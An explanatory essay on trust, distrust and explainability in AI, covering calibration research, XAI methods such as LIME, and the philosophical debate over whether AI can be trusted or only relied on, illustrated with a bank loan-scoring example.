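# When human trust in AI is warranted, and what explanations contribute to it

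## What do trust, trustworthiness and explainability mean?

Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask when and why people are willing to depend on AI systems, and whether they are right to do so. Explainable AI (XAI) is a neighbouring field that develops methods for showing people how a system works or why it gave a particular output. The two fields are connected by the common advice that giving people explanations of a system will make them trust it. Interest in trust in AI has grown fast. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) reports 157 Google Scholar results for "trust in AI" for all years up to 2017, and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023 alone.

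Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and can be introduced with a loan decision. A loan officer at a bank is reviewing an application for 20,000 euros. Her screen shows a high number from a credit-scoring model, a program that has learned from past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, but she makes the decision. The bank loses money if she lends and the applicant defaults, and it loses a customer if she turns away someone who would have repaid. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) use the same setting in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* and point out that the applicant also risks being refused or charged a higher interest rate than he deserves.

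### Attitude, property and act

Trust is a relation between a trustor (here the officer), a trustee (the model) and what the trustor depends on the trustee to do. The officer may trust the model to rank salaried applicants by risk but not to price a mortgage. Benk and colleagues give the example of a patient who may trust a dentist with a root canal but not with heart surgery. Jacovi and colleagues call the third element a contract, meaning the behaviour, stated or assumed, that the trustor counts on. A contract might be that the model is accurate or that it does not discriminate by ethnicity, and a model can meet one of these while violating the other.

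Trust is an attitude. The officer trusts the score if she believes it will be accurate and accepts that she will suffer if it is not. Trustworthiness is the model's ability to fulfil the contract, regardless of what anyone believes about it. Reliance is an act, such as declining the application because of the score.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic equipment, places trust and reliance in a chain from social psychology. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Because other things also affect behaviour, people's decisions alone do not show whether they trust a system. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. A loan officer may trust the score but overrule it because she has known the applicant's business for ten years. Another may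 not trust the score but follow it every time because the bank's rules require it.

People can also trust a system that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is, and Lee and See give real cases of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting its automatic navigation system after it malfunctioned. They did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit the equipment could have provided. Trust can even depend on things that have no bearing on trustworthiness. In one study that Lee and See review, a formal photograph of the author increased readers' trust in a research article, while an informal one reduced it.

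### What people look for in a trustee

The standard account of why people trust one another comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to make oneself "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control it. They then name the qualities that she looks for:

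- Ability is competence within some domain. A gifted analyst may be hopeless with customers.
- Benevolence is a wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Consistency is not enough, since a person can be consistently selfish.

Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who wonders whether to confide in a mentor. A highly skilled mentor with a spotless reputation but no attachment to the employee might use a confession of mistakes in whatever way suits the company. A kind mentor who does not understand office politics might wreck the employee's career by accident. Weakness in any of the qualities can therefore undermine trust, although they treat each as a matter of degree and do not specify how weak one can be before trust fails. They also include the trustor's general propensity to trust, which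 matters most when she knows little about the trustee.

On this account, trust is an attitude that carries no risk until the trustor acts on it. She acts if her trust is greater than the risk she sees in the situation. The officer might rely on the score to decide on a 500-euro overdraft but not a 500,000-euro loan, while trusting it equally in both cases. The outcome then changes the trustor's view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, and so her trust the next time.

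Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his employees can predict his reaction, so they don't trust him enough to bring him any.

It is unclear how much of this popular definition applies to a credit-scoring model. Mayer and colleagues restrict it to cases where the trustor perceives the other party as acting with volition. They say that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Philosophers who think trust requires the possibility of betrayal would say that the officer likewise takes a risk on the model but does not trust it. Benevolence is the hardest item in their list to apply, because the model has no wishes regarding the officer.

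Lee and See get around this difficulty by asking what kinds of information trust in a machine can rest on. They name performance, process and purpose, and match these to ability, integrity and benevolence. Performance is the machine's record, such as how often applicants with a given score defaulted. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the case in hand. Purpose is what the designers built it for, which matters to the officer because a model built for credit cards may be a poor guide to business loans. Trust between people often begins with observed behaviour and ends in something like faith, but with machines the order can reverse. Lee and See report an experiment in which operators who had read a description of what the automation was for started with a high level of faith-like trust. An officer in her first week is in the same position, because she has a vendor's brochure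 but no track record by which to judge the model.

"Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance" defines trust a little differently, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Calling trust an attitude rather than a willingness separates it from the intention to act, which workload or self-confidence can change even when trust stays the same.

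### Too much trust and too little

Lee and See plot a user's trust against the automation's capability. On the diagonal, trust is calibrated, meaning it matches how trustworthy the system is. Above the diagonal, trust is too high, which leads to misuse, or relying on the system where it does not deserve it. Below the diagonal, trust is too low, which leads to disuse, or rejecting help that would have been good. For single decisions, the corresponding terms are overreliance, following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance, rejecting it when it is right.

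Trust can be right on average but poorly calibrated for particular groups. Suppose the model is right about 95 of every 100 salaried applicants and 65 of every 100 self-employed ones. The officer sees equal numbers of each and trusts the model as if it were right about 80 of every 100. Her trust matches the model's average accuracy, but she relies on the score too much for self-employed applicants and too little for salaried ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which differences in capability are reflected in differences in trust.

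Calibrated trust does not prevent every mistake. If the model is right more often than the loan officer and she cannot spot its errors, it is sensible for her to follow it, but some of the loans will still go bad, so a single case of overreliance does not prove that she trusted the model too much.

Miscalibrated trust can persist because people who distrust a system do not use it, and so may never see that it has improved. In the experiments that Lee and See review, trust did not fully recover when reliability did. The danger of too much trust is complacency. People who monitored reliable automation while doing other work missed failures, whereas people with no other task caught almost all of them. A loan officer with forty files a day resembles the busy group. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", is still good advice.

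### Distrust

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. Distrust is the belief that a system may not keep its contract, together with a refusal to be exposed to that risk. Suppose a loan officer has watched three applicants with excellent scores default. He distrusts the model if he now believes it may fail him and refuses to lend on the basis of its scores. His colleague, who has never seen the model, neither trusts nor distrusts it because she has no belief about whether it will work.

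The meaning of "distrust" varies, which can confuse readers. Lee and See use it for any trust that falls short of the system's capability. By their definition, if the model is poor, the colleague does not distrust it, because his low trust matches its capability.

Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, argue that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so a person can have a lot of both. They describe low trust as a lack of confidence and high distrust as active wariness. Part of their evidence comes from a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation, in which 5 of the 12 items are about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those items and add them to the rest, but a statistical check found that trust and distrust fitted better as two related factors than as one scale. This evidence is only suggestive. Negatively worded questions can cluster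 together because of their wording, and Peters and Visser themselves report a complaint from organisational psychology that work on the two-dimensional view mostly repeats common sense instead of testing it.

Trusting and distrusting something at once also seems contradictory, since nobody can both accept and refuse the same exposure to risk. Specifying what the trust is about resolves most of this problem. The officer can trust the score for salaried applicants, distrust it for self-employed applicants, and monitor it for both.

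### Kinds of explanation

Explainability is the degree to which people can get an understandable account of how a system works or why it gave an output. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. A small decision tree, for example, is a set of questions (has the applicant missed a payment in the last two years? do his debts exceed 40 per cent of his income?) with a verdict at the end of each path, and a loan officer can follow the path that led to the applicant's verdict. A tree with thousands of branches is too large to serve as its own explanation.

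For models too large to read, researchers compute explanations afterwards, which they call post-hoc explanations. Feature attribution gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. The officer might see that this applicant's estimated risk of default is 32 per cent against an average of 12, with 15 points of the difference coming from late payments, 9 from existing debt, and 4 points off for a steady job. One of the first popular methods, LIME, estimates contributions by experiment. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original:

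g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a feature of the application, and the corresponding w is its attribution. The formula approximates the model only for applicants similar to this one.

Saliency maps apply the same idea to pictures and text by shading the pixels or words that mattered most to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For example, the applicant's score would have passed the bank's limit if the applicant had owed 4,000 euros less. Explanations by example show past cases that resemble the present one. Influence functions, a related technique, estimate how the output would change if the developers had left a given record out of the training data.

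Language models have made free-text explanations common. A model can write a fluent, careful-sounding paragraph of reasons along with its verdict. It generates this paragraph in the same way as the rest of its text, so the fluency is not evidence that the verdict depended on those reasons.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the process that produced the output. Suppose the model leans heavily on the applicant's postcode, but the explanation lists income and debt. This explanation is unfaithful, even though the officer finds it convincing. A readable decision tree is always faithful, because the officer is reading the process itself. LIME's formula is an approximation, so it can be more or less faithful. A counterfactual may correctly state what would change the score without describing how the model computes it. Faithfulness alone does not help the officer much, since a printout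 of every number inside a neural network would be completely faithful but useless to her. Ribeiro and colleagues, who devised LIME, said that explanations help to win people's trust if they are "faithful and intelligible" (quoted in Peters and Visser).

### An aim that few researchers define

Ribeiro and colleagues name trust as the purpose and separate trusting a prediction from trusting a model but, as Peters and Visser note, do not say what trusting is. Both the purpose and the omission are typical. Jacovi and colleagues make the same complaint about XAI research in general, which often gives trust as a motive but seldom explains how the methods are supposed to produce it. The imbalance also appears in *Trust in AI* (Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues, 2024), a review of 329 papers that lists 53 under explainability, transparency and interpretability, and 16 under theories and definitions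 of trust.

Researchers who borrow a definition of trust still do not always apply it consistently. According to Benk and colleagues, an earlier review of 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions by Vereschak and colleagues found that researchers took definitions from the social sciences but failed to build them properly into their studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, but a few sentences later treats "actual trust" and the trustworthiness of the system as the same thing. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) objects that current discussion hardly explores how the people who must trust AI systems understand the word "trust".

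Disagreement over definitions would do little harm if researchers always stated which one they used. Suppose the bank adds explanations to its scoring model and announces that trust has gone up. That may mean that officers reported more confidence in a survey, or that they followed the score more often. Neither result would show whether they now follow the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

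## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Some philosophers would object to the bank's announcement however the change was measured. They think a loan officer can rely on a credit-scoring model but cannot trust it, because trust is a relationship between people. If they are right, "trust in AI" is at best a figure of speech, and governments that call for trustworthy AI are asking for something impossible.

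### Disappointment and betrayal

The argument goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's essay "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) restates her point that a person who lets you down after you trusted him has betrayed you, while a device that fails has only disappointed your expectations. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) gives the everyday examples of a computer that will not turn on, a lift that is out of order, and a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work. These may make someone furious, but they don't betray him as a friend would by passing on his secret.

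Most philosophers conclude that trust is reliance plus something more, since people often rely on each other without trust. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) retells Baier's best-known example, in which Immanuel Kant took his walk in Königsberg so punctually that his neighbours could plan part of their day by it. They relied on him, but he would not have betrayed them by staying indoors one afternoon. Nancy Potter describes an employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know his reasons can rely on him, and he could disappoint them, but he could not betray their trust because they never trusted him.

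Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. Baier thought it was goodwill towards the person relying. Karen Jones adds responsiveness, meaning that a trustor expects the other person to be moved by the thought that she is counting on him. This gives trust a use that reliance lacks, because telling a friend you are counting on him can make him more likely to do what you need. For Katherine Hawley, I trust you if I believe you have a commitment and will meet it. This requires less of the trustee, whose motive doesn't matter.

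All three explain why Kant's neighbours did not trust him. He did not walk for their benefit, probably did not know they were counting on him, and had promised them nothing. The employer is a harder case because he has neither goodwill nor responsiveness, but does have an obligation to treat his staff fairly, and they expect him to meet it. If motives don't matter, their reliance on him seems to count as trust. An account that requires so little in the way of motive is also the easiest to extend to machines, and several defenders of trust in AI start with such an account.

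### Ryan's case against trusting AI

In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI asks people to trust the technology itself as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan accepts trust in the people and organisations but objects to trust in the technology, by which he means narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks).

He divides trust into five components. The trustor is confident that the trustee will do something, believes the trustee is competent to do it, is vulnerable if it does not happen, could be betrayed by the trustee, and thinks the trustee will act from a suitable motive. AI can satisfy the first three. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home, it may well be able to, and she is certainly vulnerable if it does not. The difficulty is with betrayal and motive, on which the main philosophical accounts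 of trust disagree.

| Account of trust | What the trustor counts on | Can failure be betrayal? | Does AI qualify, for Ryan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | A prediction that the trustee will perform, whatever the motive | No | Yes |
| Affective | The trustee's goodwill towards her | Yes | No, because it feels nothing |
| Normative | The trustee's doing what it ought to do | Yes | No, because it cannot bear blame |

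AI fails the affective account because nothing matters to it. Developers can program a system to imitate an emotional reaction, but it will not be moved by someone's dependence on it. The normative account requires a trustee who understands what the trustor expects, can refuse for moral reasons, and can appropriately be blamed. For example, if a friend asks you to keep secret that he has a politician locked in his basement, you should call the police, and a trustee has to be able to recognize that. Ryan argues that an AI system has no such moral responsibility.

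AI does satisfy the remaining account, the rational one, but he dismisses that account as describing reliance rather than trust. If trust were only prediction from past behaviour, Potter's staff would trust their employer. Trust also follows past behaviour less closely than prediction does. Drawing on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, he points out that people make peace treaties with those who have broken their word before. Competent judges with the same evidence should also agree on how reliable someone is, but they may disagree on whether to trust her.

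Joshua Hatherley (2020) reaches the same conclusion about medical AI. He writes that relying on someone involves predicting what they will do, while trusting them involves judging what they ought to do. A diagnostic program does not know that a doctor is relying on it, so she has no basis for moral expectations of it. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, quotes Hatherley's verdict that the pursuit of trustworthy AI is "a notable conceptual misunderstanding". DeCamp and Tilburt fear that if patients come to treat accuracy as the whole of trust, they may value their doctors less whenever a program is more accurate, and lose sight of the moral side of a doctor's care.

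Ryan sees three harms in talk of trustworthy AI. It diminishes trust between people, it encourages users to attribute human qualities to machines, and it lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. The third is the most serious. Andreas Matthias had argued that holding the makers of learning systems responsible would be unfair, because nobody fully controls how those systems act. Ryan replies that it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decision. He would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and demand trustworthiness from the organisations that use it.

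Ryan's worry about responsibility is reasonable, but it is a prediction about behavior, and he offers no evidence that people who say they trust a machine blame its makers any less. His conceptual argument rejects the rational account largely because that account does not allow for betrayal, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that every kind of trust can be betrayed.

### Trust without goodwill

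According to Viehoff, C. Thi Nguyen (2022) thinks that to trust something is to rely on it with an unquestioning attitude. You stop asking whether you can depend on it, and you tend to dismiss the question if it comes up. On this view, people can trust a rope or the ground under their feet as well as a friend. They need to, because nobody who kept checking everything could get much done. A loan officer in her third year of using a scoring model trusts it in this sense if she glances at the score and moves on to the next file.

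Baier's contrast seems to count against Nguyen, because nobody feels betrayed by a rope. Viehoff defends him by arguing that "betrayal" is often too strong a word even between people. He is slightly annoyed when a student he trusted to attend misses an online office hour. Conversely, a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert feels something worse than disappointment. He suggests that both cases involve surprise, the sudden reversal of an expectation that the person had stopped examining.

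That answer is incomplete. Surprise explains why the bow's failure feels worse than the failure of a printer that everyone in the office distrusts, but it does not explain why the friend who gave away the secret owes an apology when the bow does not. Nguyen's account also reverses Baier's verdict on Königsberg, because the neighbours would have trusted Kant as soon as they stopped thinking about whether he would appear. Emma Gordon (2022) raises the converse problem, with cases in which someone seems to trust a person while still checking up on them. Nguyen describes a real attitude that matters a great deal for AI, but it does not look like the one Baier had in mind.

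Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò defend a similar view of medical AI. In their terms, a doctor has simple trust in a program if she has had good results with its treatment recommendations and now relies on them without checking. If she also judges the program trustworthy, she has trust in its fullest form. They avoid treating the program as a person, but Durán and Pozzi ask why giving up the checks should turn reliance into trust, when people rely on many things they never check.

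Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, begin with the trustee instead of the trustor. They argue that people can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that learning it has no goodwill would not settle the question. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from its design function, which is what its maker intended it to do, and its etiological function, which comes from its history. Knives, for example, have the function of cutting because earlier knives cut, people benefited, and this is part of why knives still exist. When the two functions conflict, the etiological function takes precedence.

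Suppose a cancer-detection program cannot recognise the simplest tumours because its designers left them out. It does everything its design requires, yet nobody would call it trustworthy. On Simion and Kelp's account, this is because such programs continue to exist partly because they find tumours, which gives each of them an obligation to find tumours, and this program fails to meet it. They use the same idea to explain why official lists of what makes AI trustworthy (safe, fair, explainable and so on) should not apply equally to every system. Credit-scoring systems plausibly have an obligation to be explainable, since people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A complicated diagnostic system may have no such obligation to patients, who would understand little of the explanation.

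This account explains part of Baier's contrast between trust and reliance, because it separates trustworthiness from predictability without appealing to feelings. Kant's walks were regular, but their function was not to tell his neighbours the time, so he broke no obligation by staying in. But the account does not explain why only some failures give people grounds for feeling betrayed. A broken lift also fails to do what it is supposed to do, yet the person waiting for it has no such grounds.

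Another problem with the appeal to history is that the applicant and the bank can want different things from the same model, and its history may favour the bank. Suppose scoring models survive because they make money for banks, partly by overcharging applicants from poor districts. A model that kept overcharging them would be functioning in the way that explains its survival. Simion and Kelp say that AI should be just insofar as justice is part of its proper functioning, and here it might not be.

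Philip Nickel (2022) tries to keep more of the moral side of trust. In his account, a doctor trusts a diagnostic program when she gives it discretion over something that matters and expects it to serve its purpose as it ought to. If it fails, she blames the designers. Viehoff objects that if the designers are the ones who betrayed her, her trust should likewise have been in them. Even so, he sees promise in accounts that keep part of the moral side of trust.

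### Choosing what the word should mean

Viehoff treats the dispute as a choice about which concept of trust it would be best for people to use, rather than a question about what trust really is. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of their feelings when trust fails, and allow distrust to be something other than the absence of trust. He compares accounts that limit trust to agents with accounts that extend it to objects, and finds neither kind clearly better as long as everyone knows which concept they are using.

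The danger comes when people speak of trusting a machine and carry over the assumptions that go with trusting a friend. This confusion worries Ryan. Viehoff doubts that it is common, and cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who thought AI could be trustworthy were no more likely to assign it full moral responsibility. Where the confusion does exist, he adds, changing how people understand trust in machines could correct it without forbidding the word "trust".

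Viehoff also points to a problem that the critics overlook. If trust cannot apply to machines, neither can distrust, and people can only decline to rely on them. He thinks it is useful for people to be able to express wariness and even resentment when large companies impose systems that few people understand. Public distrust might also push designers to meet a higher standard. He concedes that these predictions about language are hard to verify.

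There is a strong case for being wary of an AI system, but the case for resenting one is more doubtful. An applicant who resents the scoring model blames it instead of the bank, which is the mistake Ryan wanted to prevent. Wariness does not depend on trust in the moral sense. An officer can protect herself by distrusting the model, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, without thinking that it has wronged anyone.

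### Systems that talk

Jacovi and colleagues offer another reply to Baier, which is that users do attribute intent to AI. If trust depends on how the trustor sees the trustee, people can trust a machine even if it has no intentions. This reply is more convincing for a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences than for a model that outputs a number. It also fits part of Baier's contrast, because someone who takes a chatbot for a companion may feel betrayed by it.

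However, the contrast concerns which reaction is appropriate, and a sincere feeling can still be mistaken. Herman Tavani imagines ordering the robot chauffeur of a future car to run a red light to get his wife to hospital. The robot refuses. He feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its program left it no freedom to do otherwise. Ryan would call the trust misplaced. So people trust AI partly because they attribute intent to it, but this does not show that AI is a proper object of that trust.

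Pritchard applies this to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, as a source of information. He agrees that people often trust these systems as they would a person, but argues that these people are mistaken. To be trusted as a person, an informant must at least believe what she tells you. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons. But a pupil who gave up her own creationist beliefs because of those lessons would feel betrayed on learning that the teacher did not believe what she taught. In Pritchard's view, generative AI is more like a thermometer than an insincere speaker, because it does not understand its own sentences and so has no beliefs to misreport.

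This argument depends on the claim that such systems have no beliefs or understanding, which Pritchard acknowledges some researchers dispute. He concludes that they are indifferent to truth partly because a chatbot readily withdraws a false statement when a user challenges it. That is weak evidence, since a person anxious to please also backs down. He leaves open whether AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, will qualify for trust, but he doubts it because developers usually describe them as extensions of generative AI. Others set a less demanding standard. Georg Starke and colleagues, for instance, credit AI with a minimal kind of agency that comes from its role in human activities. Durán and Pozzi reply that it is unclear whether anything so minimal could carry responsibility. Being able to book a flight or move money does not by itself make an AI agent an appropriate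 target of blame.

Pritchard then argues that generative AI is not trustworthy even as a device. A trustworthy device has to be safe, meaning that it could not easily fail, and a device can have a high success rate without being safe. No sensible person would trust a parachute that opens 99 times in 100 but almost jams every time. Likewise, if you believe your lottery ticket has lost because the odds are so long, you are nearly certain to be right, but you do not know that it has lost until you read the result. Pritchard places generative AI in the same category because it is usually right but can easily invent a fact or a source. Someone who believes a claim only because a chatbot made it therefore does not know it, though she can come to know it by checking.

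The advice to check is sensible, but the conclusion is too broad, because whether an answer could easily have been wrong depends on the question. A chatbot may be very unlikely to get the capital of France wrong but quite likely to invent a court case on an obscure point of law. People trust a system for particular tasks, so safety has to be judged for each task too.

### The people behind the system

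If the machine is the wrong thing to trust, the obvious alternative is the people who make and run it. Ryan gives the example of eBay, whose users rely on the website to work but trust the company to deal with fraud. Jeff Buechner and Tavani had argued that people can trust a whole network of humans and programs, just as a passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of staff. Ryan replies that the passenger's complaint is against the organisation and doesn't require her to trust the airline's software.

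The security writer Bruce Schneier makes a related case in his talk *AI and Trust*. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which rests on what you know of someone's character and intentions, from social trust, which lets strangers deal with each other because laws and technology constrain them. You rely on interpersonal trust when you ask a friend to take a package across town, and on social trust when you pay the Post Office to do it. Schneier expects people to mistake AI services for friends because they converse, and companies to profit from the mistake. A chatbot might recommend a hotel because it is the best choice or because the hotel paid the company, and the chatbot's friendly manner makes it hard to tell which. He wants governments to regulate the companies rather than the machines, to impose duties of loyalty like those that bind doctors and lawyers, and to support AI models built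 by public bodies.

Ryan and Schneier agree about who should answer for an AI system, but disagree about what it means to trust a company. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier says that social trust is only reliability and predictability, and that companies behave as badly as the law and their reputations allow. Such a company is like Potter's employer, and by Baier's standard its customers are only relying on it. Ryan thinks a company can have real commitments to its users and break them. His case for trust in companies is stronger than the case for trust in machines, because a company can make promises, know that people depend on them, and pay compensation when it breaks them. It is less clear whether a company can also bear goodwill.

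Defenders of trust in AI can answer that all of this is trust between people by proxy. Such trust helps the loan officer decide whom to blame, but not whether to follow the score in front of her. An honest vendor can sell a model that fails for self-employed applicants. She may also have excellent test results for a model from a vendor she distrusts. Her trust in the vendor can be one reason for confidence in the model, but she still has to assess the model itself.

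### If "reliance" is the right word

Tacca, a philosopher who reviews three frameworks that support trust in AI, considers the problem still open. It may stay open for a long time, but the answer matters much less than the argument suggests. What Ryan calls reliance on AI includes confidence that it will perform, a belief in its competence, and vulnerability if it fails, which is very nearly what Lee and See, or Jacovi and colleagues, mean by trust. Anyone who stops calling this attitude trust will still need another word to distinguish it from the act of following the score.

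Most of the practical questions therefore stay the same whether the attitude is called trust or reliance. One can still ask what an officer has to believe about the model before she willingly depends on it, and whether her confidence would fall if the model got worse. One can also ask what evidence would justify that confidence, whether an explanation provides any, and what happens when the explanation is false. Developers still have to decide whether to spend their effort on explaining a system or improving it.

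If an AI model can only be relied on, not trusted, then questions about whether it means well or has wronged an applicant have to be put to the bank and the vendor instead. The distinction also makes surveys about trust harder to interpret. When a survey asks the bank's officers how far they trust the model, some may be reporting how accurate they think it is, others what they think of the company that sold it, and a few, if the model converses with them, how much they like it.

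## What must be in place before a person trusts an AI, and what is the trust for?

Jacovi and colleagues begin their account of trust in AI with risk. A person trusts a system only if something could go wrong for her. Suppose a loan officer shows a trainee how the bank's scoring model works by entering an invented applicant and reading out the score. She may think well of the model, but Jacovi and colleagues would not call this trust, because the bank is lending no money and nothing can go wrong for her. Their account also specifies what the trust is for and exactly what the trustor counts on the system to do.

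Jacovi and colleagues begin with a simple definition of trust between people, credited to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to B's actions. Many researchers also start from Mayer and colleagues' work. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of research on the kind of model behind chatbots, lists 18 definitions of trustworthiness, 6 of which draw explicitly on it. Because a credit-scoring model has no concept of anyone's best interest, Jacovi and colleagues take acting in A's interest to mean avoiding outcomes that are bad for A.

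### A risk that the trustor can see

Jacovi and colleagues define risk as an event that would be bad for the trustor, that would result from dealing with the trustee, and that may or may not happen. The trustor has to see that the event is both undesirable and possible. The loan officer meets this condition if a bad loan would hurt her and she understands that the score could be wrong. The applicant trusts the model if he believes that it will not keep him from getting a loan he deserves or raise his interest rate, although Jacovi and colleagues say this only of applicants who can choose whether to use it.

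The officer and the applicant face different risks, so they can reasonably disagree about the same model. A model that rejects every doubtful applicant protects the officer from defaults, but it also rejects many people who would have repaid. She seldom finds out about them, because someone who never got the loan cannot show that he would have repaid it.

An officer who thinks computers never make mistakes sees no risk, so by this definition she does not trust the model at all. This is odd, because she is especially likely to follow a wrong score, and most people would say she trusts the model blindly. The officer in her third year with the model, who glances at the score and moves on, fits the definition more easily. She no longer thinks about errors, but she would admit that they happen if asked. The definition covers her if knowing about a risk counts as perceiving it, even when she doesn't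 have it in mind. Jacovi and colleagues do not say whether it counts, and a stricter reading of their definition would exclude much of people's everyday confidence in machines.

### What the trust is for

Trust lets people act together without knowing how things will turn out. Jacovi and colleagues cite the sociologist Barbara Misztal's view that trust makes social life predictable and collaboration easier. They follow the psychologist Robert Hoffman in treating trust in machines as an attempt to anticipate the effects of the machines' behaviour under risk. A loan officer who trusts the model can plan on good scores going mostly to people who repay, and an applicant who trusts it can apply without fearing an arbitrary refusal.

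Anticipation in this sense does not require the officer to guess the score for each file, since she would not need the model if she could. Anticipation and trust also do not always occur together. She may trust the model and be quite wrong about what it will do. She may also predict that it will refuse every applicant under 25, and therefore not trust it to judge young people. Jacovi and colleagues add that anticipation is the user's goal and not necessarily the developer's. A vendor can profit from an officer's trust whether or not she anticipates anything correctly.

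They use "anticipation" in two senses, however. Sometimes it means believing that the model will work as intended, which is part of trusting it. At other times it means correctly foreseeing what the model will do. Only correct foresight can be the goal, since otherwise everyone who trusted a system would achieve the goal just by trusting it. The officer wants her expectation to be true, preferably because the model is good rather than by luck, which is the difference between warranted and unwarranted trust.

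### A model that is right half the time

It is still unclear what she expects. "I trust the model" usually means "I trust it to be correct", and Jacovi and colleagues show that even this is vague. They compare a program that answers yes-or-no questions at random with a trained model whose errors follow a pattern. Both are right 50 per cent of the time. Jacovi and colleagues do not break that figure down by group, so suppose that the question is whether an applicant will repay, and that there are 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. If the trained model is right about 90 people in group A and 10 in group B, it is right about 100 of the 200 applicants, or 50 per cent.

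Now suppose the officer learns the pattern. She follows the model in group A and does the opposite of what it recommends in group B. There are only two possible answers, so reversing the model's recommendations turns its 90 errors in group B into 90 correct decisions.

| What the officer does | Right in group A | Right in group B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a coin | about 50 | about 50 | about 50% |
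| Follows the model for everyone | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Follows it in A, reverses it in B | 90 | 90 | 90% |
| Follows it in A, uses her own judgement in B (right 70 times in 100) | 90 | 70 | 80% |

She can now anticipate when the model will be correct, even though the model has not changed. Learning the coin's record would not help her do this, because the coin's errors have no pattern.

The gain is this large only because the model is worse than chance in group B. If it were right about 50 of the 100 people there, she would be right 70 per cent of the time whether she followed it everywhere or reversed its answers in group B. Knowing the pattern would then only help her see where she needed other evidence. Models that are reliably wrong about a whole group are probably rare, since a developer who noticed the problem could reverse those answers before selling the model.

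An officer who relies on a model might depend on its overall accuracy or on a known pattern in its errors, and she has to say which she means. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness is trust that the user has access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, not trust in its general performance. This goes too far, because if a model were right about 98 of every 100 applicants and its errors had no visible pattern, an officer could still sensibly count on it to be correct.

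Her use of the model for group B also shows that reliance can be useful without trust. She reverses the model's answers there because she expects them to be wrong, but nobody has promised to keep them wrong. If the vendor fixes the problem next month without telling her, and the model is then right about 90 people in group B, she will be wrong about those 90 if she keeps reversing its answers.

### From commitments to contracts

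Undertakings of this kind are central to Katherine Hawley's account, in which trusting someone means believing that she has a commitment and relying on her to meet it. Distrusting someone means believing that she has the commitment but not relying on her to meet it ("Trust, Distrust and Commitment", 2014). Hawley uses "commitment" very broadly, so a commitment can be weighty or trivial, and it can come with a role rather than a promise. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a best friend who has never said that she will support you in hard times, but whose absence then would rightly feel like a betrayal.

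Hawley thinks neither trust nor distrust is appropriate where there is no commitment. She imagines two armed strangers meeting in the desert in the Wild West, where everyone knows no rules apply. One may be very confident that the other will let him live. But the other has never committed to doing so, so shooting would show many vices but not untrustworthiness.

Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, accepts most of Hawley's account but gives a counterexample to its definition of distrust. Hilary knows that an online shop has promised to deliver before Christmas and has good reason to think it will, but she buys a present from a local shop to support local business. She recognises the online shop's commitment and does not rely on it, so by Hawley's definition she distrusts the shop, which is plainly wrong. Tallant therefore adds that a person distrusts someone only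 if she does not rely on them because she doubts whether she can. He also changes the definition of trust so that Hilary can trust the online shop without ordering anything, provided she believes she could rely on it if she did.

Likewise, a bank officer who stops using the scoring model because the licence has become too expensive does not distrust it.

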